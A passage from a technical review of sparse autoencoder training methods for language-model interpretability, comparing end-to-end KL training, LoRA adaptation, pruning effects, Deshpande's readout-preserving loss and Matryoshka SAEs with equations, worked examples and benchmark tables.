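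The reply works if the goal is to reproduce the output. But most people who use SAEs also want to know how the model computes its output, and the output-only SAEs show that an SAE can reproduce the output without preserving that computation. The downstream terms are a sensible response, but they also train the SAE to reduce later-layer error, so a low error is no longer independent evidence that the model computes its output in the usual way. Stability across seeds is better evidence here, because no term in the loss rewards it.

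Output KL is also useful for evaluating SAEs that were not trained on it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for example, extends the measure to sparse codes that span several layers and estimates the importance of parts of the code by how much removing them further increases the KL.

#### Are the latents still interpretable?

Braun and colleagues tested the interpretability of about 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE. As in the automated test described earlier, one language model explained each latent and another made predictions from the explanation, but here the second model predicted the latent's values on 20 strongly activating texts.

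Downstream and local SAEs with a similar L0 did not differ significantly in average score at any of the three layers. Among SAEs with a similar rise in loss, the downstream SAEs scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. But these downstream SAEs also had about half the L0 of the local ones, which may fully explain their higher scores.

The paper's claim that end-to-end training does not reduce interpretability rests on the downstream SAEs, because these tests did not include the output-only SAEs, whose latents varied most between seeds. The test texts all activated the latent strongly, so the scores provide little evidence about what a latent does when it fires weakly.

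### Fine-tuning at the end of training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the same benefit at a fraction of the cost. The expense of end-to-end training goes beyond the extra work per step. Ordinary SAE training can save a layer's activations once and reuse them for many SAEs, and it never has to run the layers above. Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs end to end at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computation to collect activations. He therefore trains on squared error as usual and adds output KL only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

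$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The program recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. If the squared error is 100 and the KL is 0.2, then $\alpha$ is 500 and each term contributes 50. The total stays at 100, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first phase still has about the right strength.

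This fine-tune reduced the extra loss from inserting the SAE by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents. At 20 it did worse and had not converged. Karvonen describes the end-to-end baseline as training on output KL plus squared error at the SAE's own layer, so it differs from both of Braun's methods, which don't include that squared error in their losses.

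Karvonen also fine-tuned one SAE on KL alone. The loss after insertion was practically the same as with KL and squared error together, but the squared error was significantly worse. An SAE can therefore probably preserve the model's output without the poor reconstructions of output-only SAEs, at least when training starts from an SAE that already reconstructs well.

#### What the fine-tune corrects

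Several simpler corrections had a similar effect. Karvonen left the SAE unchanged and passed its reconstruction through a small trainable correction, such as

$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices that together change only a few directions. This gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, as did a small neural network in the same place. Adding either correction after fine-tuning brought little further gain. In another test, a very restricted update of the SAE's own weights (rank 2) achieved more than half of the gain. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected source of error.

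These corrections take only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as input, so they cannot restore information that $\hat{x}$ has lost. Any improvement must come from information that $\hat{x}$ still contains in a form the frozen network handles badly. If the corrections achieve 60% of an improvement that closes 20% to 50% of the gap, then at least 12% to 30% of the extra loss is due to the form of the information rather than its absence. The true share could be higher, since a better correction might recover more.

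#### The effect on concepts

Improving the model's output did not reliably make the latents better concept detectors. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from SAEBench for 15 million tokens and repeated several of the benchmark's tests. One of these, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the latents for one concept and checks whether the probe for that concept gets worse while probes for other concepts do not.

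ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests changing one fact at a time, but got worse at spurious correlation removal. TopK SAEs changed less and in nearly the opposite way. They improved somewhat on spurious correlation removal and TPP but got worse on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more to gain because they reconstruct worse and suffer from shrinkage. That would explain why their scores changed more, but not why their spurious correlation removal score fell.

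SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse than the others on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and spurious correlation removal, despite similar loss after insertion. Karvonen suspects that the order of the training text caused this, since training on output KL requires whole passages, and neighbouring tokens are correlated. But the SAEs trained on squared error in this comparison were trained on the same text in the same order, so correlated tokens could explain the difference only if they harm KL training more. He also tested fine-tuning with batches 16 times as large and found only minor differences. He also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to the model's computations, which may be more entangled than the features that score well on the benchmarks. The results neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

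How much a fine-tune can change concentration depends on which weights it trains. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a KL fine-tune that trains only the decoder, for about 20 million tokens, and freezes the encoder and its biases. The latents' activations on each token stay the same, so a probe on them must score the same, and only the reconstruction changes. A decoder-only fine-tune therefore cannot improve compatibility by making concept detection worse, although it could still affect tests such as RAVEL that edit the model through the decoder.

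### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

A cheaper way to use information about later layers is to let it influence which latents fire. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the squared-error loss but changed the TopK rule. As the earlier argument about gradients implies, they found that the length of an error predicts its effect on the loss poorly. Perturbations of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude. Their gradient SAE ranks each latent by

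$$s_i = z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's value before selection, $d_i$ its decoder column and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation. The product $z_i\,\lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert$ estimates how much the loss would change without this latent. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. Suppose one latent has a value of 3 and a gradient term $\lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert$ of 0.00001, while another has a value of 1 and a gradient term of 0.0001. They score 6 and 11, so the weaker latent is chosen.

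On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and raised the loss slightly less at a given L0. They also had fewer latents that never fired, 34% compared with 43% at an L0 of 32. The clearest difference was in steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the output. On average, steering with a gradient SAE latent raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as steering with a TopK latent. The strongest latents of both types had similar effects, and the higher average came from the gradient SAEs having fewer latents with no effect.

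The steering result follows partly from the selection rule, which favours directions to which the loss is sensitive. The smaller loss increase also warrants some caution, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the true next token, which is not yet in the model's input. If the SAE uses the same rule during testing, its choice of latents can carry information about that token.

Researchers could instead weight the squared error by how much each direction matters for a task. Deshpande's comparisons on artificial data included a loss of this type for a readout with frozen weights.

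### Adapting the network around a fixed SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the language model and froze the SAE. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ in place and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns, it contains about 5.3 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 74,000. Chen and colleagues trained these corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

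For the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, only the layers after the SAE were adapted, because adapting earlier layers would have changed the activations entering the SAE and could have changed its L0. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap across different widths, layers, L0 values and model sizes up to 27 billion parameters. The adapted layers received exactly the same reconstructions as before, so at least this much of the gap was due to a mismatch between the reconstruction and the frozen weights, not to missing information.

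The correction seems fairly simple, since adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. Activations in later layers also moved slightly closer to the original model's, unlike with Braun's output-only SAEs. But the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

Adapting the model with LoRA was much faster than output-only end-to-end training of the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, LoRA reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while the end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, the end-to-end SAE was slower but eventually reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate of the end-to-end SAEs and say that these SAEs may not have fully converged, so the size of the speedup is uncertain. Karvonen later compared LoRA with his own method of fine-tuning the SAE, using one TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than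 adapting the whole model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

Adaptation has a clearer advantage when researchers insert several SAEs at once, because the errors compound. Researchers may want to do this to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another. LoRA reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven.

#### Concept scores without a new SAE

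Chen and colleagues also ran SAEBench on a TopK SAE before and after adapting all layers of the model. The best score for spurious correlation removal rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and the best TPP score rose from 0.372 to 0.412. The score for a probe on one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. Automated interpretability and absorption worsened very slightly.

The SAE had not changed, and adapters after it cannot affect the code it produces, so the better probe score must come from the adapted layers before it, which altered the activations it received. If the gain is real, adapting the model made its concepts easier for this SAE to represent. But the gain of 0.028 is smaller than the 0.035 difference that Chanin found necessary to rule out noise in SAEBench's original one-latent probe.

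### SAEs on pruned models

A model can be adapted to an SAE, but people more often change a model for other reasons and would like to keep using the SAEs they already have. Pruning, for example, sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it takes fewer resources to run.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They compared each model's original SAEs with SAEs trained from scratch on the pruned model. Overall, the original SAEs did about as well or slightly worse, but on attention outputs at layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE scored higher on preserving the output (0.852 compared with 0.824). This may mean the new SAE was not trained as well, since it should have an advantage on the activations it was trained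 on.

They also pruned the SAEs themselves. With a quarter of its weights removed, the Gemma SAE was still comparable to the newly trained one. In GPT-2, SAEs for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs lost little reconstruction quality even with 90% of their weights removed.

#### Which weights to remove

Whether an old SAE still fits depends on how the pruning changes the activations. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, bound the SAE's reconstruction error on the pruned model using its original error and a quantity they call perturbation energy:

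$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\, x_{\mathrm{in}} \rVert_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\right)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights, $x_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the layer's input and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x_{\mathrm{in}} x_{\mathrm{in}}^\top]$. A change matters more in directions where the inputs are large.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of their inputs. Suppose a weight of 0.1 multiplies an input whose average square is 100, and a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input whose average square is 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, removing the first weight adds $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$ to the perturbation energy, while removing the second adds $0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.25$. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, but Wanda takes the size of each input into account and removes the second. SparseGPT also accounts for correlations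 between inputs.

The following averages are for SAEs at the middle layers (9 to 17) of Gemma 2 2B, after each method removed half the weights. An output score of 1 means that inserting the SAE leaves the model's output unchanged.

| Model | Output score (KL) | Explained variance | Spurious correlation removal | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
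| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning did by far the most harm, as the theory predicts. Wanda did better than SparseGPT on all four measures, although the theory suggests the opposite. The bound does not strictly cover these SAEs, because it assumes that a small change in the activation always causes a proportionally small change in the reconstruction, whereas the JumpReLU latents of the Gemma SAEs jump at their thresholds. The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy but were the most sensitive to pruning on average. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to changes that accumulate from earlier layers, which a single-layer bound does not include.

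They stress that the output score after magnitude pruning is still high, at 0.964, even though both concept scores collapse. But its distance from a perfect score more than tripled, from 0.011 to 0.036, so the output score did reflect the damage. Wanda pruning is better evidence that compatibility and concept scores can vary separately, because it left the output score unchanged while spurious correlation removal fell by 21% and TPP by 28%. The SAE may not have caused these drops, since the pruned model may itself represent the concepts less clearly.

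### Which model is being explained

Once the weights have changed, an explanation that fits the new model may not fit the old one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out their method for some purposes. They argue that if an SAE is going to be inserted anyway, LoRA brings the combined model's output closer to that of the original model. That is a good argument about the output, but different computations can produce similar outputs.

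In the earlier example of "Le chat dort", shrinkage weakened the French direction on "chat" so much that a later neuron stopped responding. An adapter that increases the neuron's weight on this direction repairs the output, and the explanation "French activates this neuron" is true of both models. Suppose instead that the SAE omits French from "chat" but keeps it on "Le". An adapted attention layer could learn to produce the same output by taking the information from "Le". Someone studying the adapted model would conclude that this layer gets the language of "chat" from the article before it, although in the original model "chat" already carried that information.

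Adapting one layer gives most of the improvement, which makes simple repairs like the first more plausible but does not rule out the second. A direct test would be to take a causal claim from the adapted model, make the corresponding change to an activation in the original model, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their method helps find more faithful explanations of how a model produces a behaviour.

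Freezing the weights does not fully solve the problem, since Braun's SAEs, trained only on the model's output, also changed the activations of later layers while producing similar output. But the original model is still available for comparison at every layer, and Karvonen's fine-tuning of the SAE achieves a similar improvement without changing the model. Fine-tuning the SAE therefore seems safer for explaining an existing model.

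With a pruned model, people usually want to explain the version they will run. A high output score shows that the SAE fits the pruned model, but not that the pruned model still resembles the original. After Wanda removed half its weights, Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 212, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 212 equally likely tokens. Chen's adapted Gemma, with an SAE inserted, had a loss of about 2.57, or a perplexity of 13, though on different text. Even if an SAE fits the pruned model perfectly, findings about the original model need to be checked again.

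## Training to preserve refitted readouts

Adding output KL to an SAE's training loss protects the frozen network's predictions. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE instead adds readout distortion to the squared error, which is meant to protect refitted readouts. In July 2026 Deshpande tried this on two small language models and measured all three properties, so the results are direct evidence on whether improving one property worsens the others.

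### Three matched pairs on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, each SAE with 16,384 latents and an average of 32 active per token. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same random weights and were trained on the same text in the same order, but only one had the readout term in its loss. Pairing removes much of the noise from random initialization, which can affect an SAE more than a small change in the loss does.

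Deshpande chose the weight of the readout term beforehand by trying seven values from 0.03125 to 1 in shorter training runs. The rule was to take the smallest weight that cut distortion by at least 10% on separate text without raising NMSE by more than 1%. The smallest value tried, 0.03125, met both conditions, so an even smaller one might have met them too.

For the final test, Deshpande fitted readouts to 128 groups of 128 fresh tokens and later inserted the same SAEs into the model. Each ratio below is the readout-trained SAE's value divided by its paired baseline's value.

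| Pair | Fall in readout distortion | NMSE ratio | Output-KL ratio | Change in IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 0.998 | 0.991 | −2.39 points |
| 2 | 11.4% | 0.997 | 0.974 | −0.88 points |
| 3 | 10.8% | 0.999 | 0.978 | −1.51 points |

Distortion fell by about 11% in every pair at practically the same L0, and squared error also fell very slightly. Deshpande's 95% interval for each pair extends about half a point either way, but it accounts only for variation in the test text. Treating the three pairs as a random sample of training runs gives a rough interval of 10.0% to 11.9%, so the gain at this layer is unlikely to be due to lucky training. The gain persisted with weaker and stronger ridge penalties, groups of 64 and 256 tokens, and groups of shuffled tokens. Single pairs at two other sites also improved, by more than 10% at block 4 of GPT-2 and by 9.1% at block 8 of Pythia-160M.

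At this weight, the readouts improve without increasing squared error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to be careful when squared errors match. In a middle layer of GPT-2, they found that a few enormous activations put 97% of the activation variance along a single direction. Their SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance in that layer but missed about 14% of the variance outside that direction.

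This problem probably doesn't affect Deshpande's comparison. Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lay outside it. If the same is true at block 8, two SAEs with equal NMSE also have equal error outside the dominant direction, even though NMSE makes that error look tiny for both. Readout distortion is less sensitive to the problem because a direction's weight levels off once the direction is strong enough to read easily.

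The method made each training step 21% longer (7.9 milliseconds instead of 6.5) and used about 6 MiB more memory. These times exclude running the language model to collect activations, which both SAEs need, so total training time rises by less than 21%. End-to-end training, by comparison, at least doubled the training time.

Using little compute per step makes the training signal noisy. Each step uses 16 random lists of labels per group, which is enough to estimate the distortion quite well but not its gradient. Deshpande found that the average gradient over 256 such draws was still off by about 14%. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so the error in a single draw must be about 2.2 times as large as the gradient. The readout term still works because training averages over tens of thousands of steps, but more labels per step might make it work better.

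### Which readouts improve

An average gain of 11% could come from a small gain on every readout or from large gains on some and losses on others. Deshpande checked this with 4,096 random lists of labels for each group of tokens, counting a difference only if it exceeded 5% of the baseline's average error. The readout-trained SAE did better on 67% to 69% of the lists and the baseline did better on 9% to 10%. On the rest, the difference was too small to count.

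These percentages say little about concepts. For a list of labels $y$, the advantage of the readout-trained SAE is

$$d_{\text{base}}(y) - d_{\text{new}}(y) = y^\top Q\, y$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix with one row per token. In every group, $Q$ had a positive trace, meaning a gain on average, but it also had some clearly negative eigenvalues, so there were always labels for which the new SAE was worse. A random list of labels mixes all 128 eigenvectors of $Q$ and therefore mostly reflects the average. Suppose the new SAE were better by one unit along 80 of them and worse by one unit along the other 48. About 98% of random targets would favour it, although it would be worse in more than a third of the directions. Since Deshpande found 9% to 10% of random targets clearly worse off, some of the losses must be substantial. Labels for a real concept are not random and could fall on either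 side.

The random targets that favoured the readout-trained SAE also changed from one training run to the next. About 32.7% of targets favoured it in all three pairs, compared with 31.8% expected by chance. The overlap should have been much larger if ordinary SAEs consistently neglected the same directions and the new loss restored them.

### What a higher weight costs

With eight times the weight on the readout term, distortion fell by 24% in all three pairs, but NMSE rose by about 7%. This trade-off between preserving refitted readouts and reducing squared error is the clearest one in the language-model results. The insertion and concept tests used SAEs with the low weight, so this result does not show a conflict with the frozen network or with concentration.

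It also describes only one training method at one training length. A reference pair that Deshpande trained on 25 million tokens had 32.5% lower distortion with only 2.9% more NMSE. If that pair had a similar weight, the trade-off worsened with longer training.

The same set of short runs contains a stranger result. Deshpande wanted to know whether a fixed weighting of directions would protect readouts as well as fitting them at every step. One candidate multiplies the squared error in a direction with variance $c$ by

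$$\frac{c}{(c + \lambda)^2}$$

With this weighting, dropping a direction incurs exactly the same penalty as in the rank theorem. For the earlier example directions A, B and C, with sizes of 100, 4 and 0.25, the weights are about 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16. Deshpande tried five strengths of this loss, aiming for an NMSE 6% to 8% above the baseline's to make the comparison with the high-weight SAEs fair. All five gave an NMSE 9% to 10% below the baseline's.

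The fair comparison therefore never took place, and whether readouts need fitting during training remains open. But an SAE trained only on squared error had 10% more squared error than one trained with an additional objective, so the baseline was far from optimal at 25 million tokens. Delisle and Tan also improved on ordinary SAEs by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In affected models, this reduced the damage from insertion by up to 44% and the error outside that direction by up to 34%, at the same sparsity. When baselines can be improved this much, a 7% rise in NMSE under one loss is weak evidence that good readouts require higher NMSE.

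In earlier runs on 100 million tokens, with strengths chosen separately for each method, the fixed weighting changed distortion by less than 1%. Another fixed loss, which divides the error in each direction by that direction's variance, increased distortion by 12%. Neither comparison was at matched NMSE. Repeating the main experiment with JumpReLU SAEs did not produce a comparison. Every setting missed the target range for L0, and about half of the latents never fired.

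### Ordinary text and the two-names task

Deshpande inserted the three pairs with the low weight into GPT-2 and ran it on 2,048 new passages of 256 tokens. To show that the readout term does no harm, Deshpande used a noninferiority test, which fixes the largest acceptable harm, called the margin, in advance. The margin was an output KL 1% higher than the baseline's, or a ratio of 1.01. The new SAE passes only if the entire 95% interval for the ratio lies below the margin, so a noisy experiment with a wide interval fails. An ordinary significance test is badly suited to showing no harm, because a small or noisy experiment will also fail to find harm.

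All three pairs passed. The readout term probably also made the reconstructions slightly more compatible with the frozen network, but this is unproven. Every interval lies below 1, with the highest upper end at 0.993, but the intervals again cover only the choice of text, and the ratio for the first pair differs from the other two by more than its interval allows. Treating the pairs as a sample of training runs gives a range of about 0.960 to 1.002. This range includes 1 but is still below the margin, so the finding of no harm holds.

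If the improvement is real, it comes mainly from a change in the direction of the errors. NMSE fell by 0.1% to 0.3%, and output KL fell by 0.9% to 2.6%. For small errors in fixed directions, KL is proportional to squared error, so the drop in NMSE would account for only a small part of the drop in KL.

The second test used 2,048 prompts from the two-names task, indirect object identification (IOI). The intact model got 99.66% of them right. In the three pairs, the model got 49, 18 and 31 more prompts wrong with the readout-trained SAE inserted than with the baseline SAE. The error in the logit difference between the two names was also larger in every pair, by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.11.

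Each of these losses is statistically clear for its own pair of SAEs. Across training runs, the change in accuracy has a rough interval of −3.5 to +0.3 points, which just includes zero. The increase in logit error has a rough interval of 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes zero, so the evidence for it is stronger, though three pairs provide only limited evidence for either result.

The noninferiority test could easily miss a loss of this kind. If the readout term lowers KL by 2% on most tokens but doubles it on tokens that depend on keeping two names apart, the overall ratio reaches the 1.01 margin only when those tokens account for nearly 3% of the baseline's total KL. Passing the test is therefore evidence about average text and gives little assurance that any particular skill is preserved.

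The IOI result shows that refitted readouts can improve while a frozen network gets worse at a task, as the rotation argument allows. It does not show that improving the readouts must make the network worse. Showing such a trade-off would require IOI accuracy to keep falling as the readout weight rises, but Deshpande tested only one weight. Even if accuracy did keep falling, a loss that combined readout distortion with output KL might prevent it.

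### Labelled concepts in Pythia-160M

Deshpande tested concentration on only one pair of SAEs, trained on 25 million tokens at block 8 of Pythia-160M. The test used the 113 probing tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, grouped into 60 families so that variants of one question would not count separately. Each probe could use one, two or five latents.

Probes on five latents had an average AUC 0.0039 lower with the readout-trained SAE than with the baseline (95% interval for the difference, −0.0069 to −0.0012). The average difference was negative for all ten random seeds of the probe, although 29 of the 60 families improved. Probes on one or two latents did not improve either. Probes on the full code and on the full reconstruction performed almost the same with either SAE, so any loss must come from selecting a few latents and not from encoding.

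A probe on all the latents can perform as well as before while probes on a few latents get worse, because rearranging a code need not destroy information. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the example of a linear autoencoder whose latents all rotate together, leaving every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose the first latent is +1 for French and −1 for English, and the second is +1 or −1 at random. The first latent alone has an AUC of 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each latent mixes the two, and the best single latent has an AUC of 0.875, while a probe on both still has an AUC of 1. Latents in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so they cannot rotate this freely, but features can still mix.

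A difference of 0.0039 between two SAEs is too small to be evidence of a harmful effect. The ten probe seeds measure variation in the probe, not in SAE training, and Chanin found that the ranking of close variants can change from one training seed to the next. Deshpande had planned to train more pairs only if the main score improved, so the experiment stopped there. The result still counts against the hope that better readouts automatically give better concept detectors.

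The information result is also limited, because lower readout distortion has not yet been shown to help with real concepts. Distortion at this layer of Pythia fell by 9.1%, but with full probes, no labelled concept became noticeably easier to read from the reconstruction on average. AUC, like accuracy, can stay the same when a readout's predictions change, and the benchmark may also be too easy for full probes. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that fine-tuning another Pythia-160M SAE for better reconstruction left the average accuracy of full-code probes at 93.7%.

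Other changes to training have affected concentration much more. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B with versions that score latents by cosine similarity, so that the length of the activation matters less. The average one-latent probe score rose from 0.667 to about 0.81 across three training seeds, while explained variance stayed within 0.4% and the insertion scores within 0.001. Concentration therefore increased substantially without a measurable loss in reconstruction or average compatibility, although sentiment detection got slightly worse.

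Whitening had a less favourable result. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) rescaled the activations before encoding so that every direction had the same variance, then reversed the rescaling before measuring the error. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, one-latent probes on TopK SAEs improved from 0.754 to 0.809. Explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794, and the insertion score fell from 0.990 to 0.968, roughly tripling its distance from a perfect score. The cosine result makes it more likely that whitening itself caused these losses, rather than a trade-off between concentration and the other two properties, though the two studies used different models.

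### Choosing which readouts to protect

Deshpande's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody else seems to have replicated its experiments. Its language-model tests treat all readouts alike. The version with declared tasks protected chosen readouts on artificial data, but it has not been tested on a language model, which Deshpande leaves to future work.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example of a readout that might benefit from this training. For a published linear probe, only 26% of the signal came from the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% came from the SAE's error. Removing the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's output changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations. The probe kept its original weights, so a refitted one might have recovered more from the reconstruction.

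Another way to weight readouts is to use the model's own. A language model's last step is a linear readout that turns the final activation into a score for every token, and it amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained one set of SAEs on the output scores and another on the same information with the amplification removed. They did this in 18 settings, combining three small language models, three text datasets and two sparsity levels.

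The SAEs trained without amplification reconstructed the unamplified activations better in all 18 settings, and those trained on scores reconstructed the scores better in 17 of them. The effect was largest in SmolLM2, where the strongest amplification is 79 times the weakest. There, removing the amplification raised explained variance for the activations by 0.057 on average and lowered it for the scores by 0.027. In Qwen3, where the ratio is 14, the changes were 0.009 and 0.003.

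This is better evidence that preserving an activation evenly conflicts with preserving what a frozen layer reads from it, because each kind of SAE does worse on the other's measure almost every time. However, all the SAEs had the same training length, and differences between training methods can shrink with longer training. In a separate test with a six-label readout, Xiao and Wilson saw a gap of 0.0198 in explained variance fall to 0.0016 when they trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 60. That readout amplified all directions almost equally, so the two goals conflicted much less.

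Neither kind of SAE improved concentration. In all 18 settings, a single raw coordinate detected a label better on average than a single latent from the SAEs without amplification.

Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, go further and discard directions that have little effect on the model's last layer. They estimate each direction's effect from the average derivative of the final activation with respect to the activation at the SAE's layer. In Gemma 2 2B they keep the 1,536 most influential of 2,304 directions. Single coordinates of the reduced activation detected concepts better on SAEBench than those of the full activation. Discarding directions helped less when combined with their new SAE design, with a slight gain when probes could use very few latents and no apparent gain otherwise. The new design beat the available SAEs on SAEBench for both Gemma and GPT-2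 small, but its gains were marginal on the tasks that Deshpande used. SAEs trained on the reduced activation are close to the opposite of Deshpande's, since a refitted readout that relies on the 768 discarded directions can recover only the information that the remaining directions duplicate.

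## Training to gather each concept into few latents

Deshpande's readout loss doesn't encourage an SAE to keep a concept in one latent. Several other training methods do, and most of them target absorption, where, for example, a latent for animals doesn't activate on elephants. Training for sparsity encourages absorption, so these methods have to penalize it elsewhere in the loss.

### Matryoshka SAEs

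A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is several SAEs in one. The standard account is by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation without any help. A larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

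$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder column, $b$ is the offset, and $\mathcal{M}$ lists the group sizes. For Gemma 2 2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK chooses the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each smaller reconstruction leaves out the later ones. Nabeshima had independently developed the same design under the same name, according to the post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*.

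The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. The text has 100 animal tokens, 30 of them elephants, and each direction has strength 1. Suppose the animal latent is in the first group and the elephant latent is only in the second.

| | Squared error, first group alone | Squared error, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 30 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 60 | 0 |

Without absorption, the first group misses only the elephant direction on the 30 elephants. With full absorption, the animal latent does not fire on them, so the first group also misses the animal direction. The standard loss includes only the last column, where the two codes are equally good.

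This protection works only between groups. If both latents enter the dictionary in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so the nested loss does not discourage absorption. More than half of the latents in the Gemma SAEs (34,816 of 65,536) are in the last group, where they can absorb one another freely. Absorption between groups can also still lower the total loss if the slot it frees on each elephant token goes to a latent that removes enough error.

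The nested loss also introduces some mixing of its own. The first group can reduce its error by tilting the animal column slightly towards "elephant". If the animal latent fires at 1 on every animal and its column contains an amount $c$ of the elephant direction, the two errors add up to

$$\underbrace{70c^2 + 30(1-c)^2}_{\text{first group}} + \underbrace{70c^2}_{\text{both groups}}$$

which is lowest at $c \approx 0.18$. The full reconstruction then puts a little "elephant" into the 70 other animals, for a squared error of 2.2 out of a total squared size of 130. This is the feature hedging described earlier, and it is one way the nested loss can worsen reconstruction. Another is that latents which would have stayed silent under absorption now take up places that other latents could have used.

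#### What it gained and cost on Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial features arranged in a tree. A standard SAE absorbed the general features, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered them with only slight mixing. The nested loss may not explain the whole improvement, because the Matryoshka SAE also had an adaptive penalty that steered it towards the true L0.

They then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data order and training settings as SAEBench's existing SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

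| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Probes on one latent did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK at every L0 from 20 to 320. Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better than all six competing designs on the two concept-removal tests, spurious correlation removal and TPP. Other designs often got worse on these measures as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs mostly held steady or improved. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

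The comparison matches the SAEs on L0 but not on reconstruction, and the Matryoshka SAE explains two points less of the variance. Raising its L0 slightly would probably close this gap. Its code would then be less sparse, but it should keep its advantage in absorption, because absorption generally falls as L0 rises.

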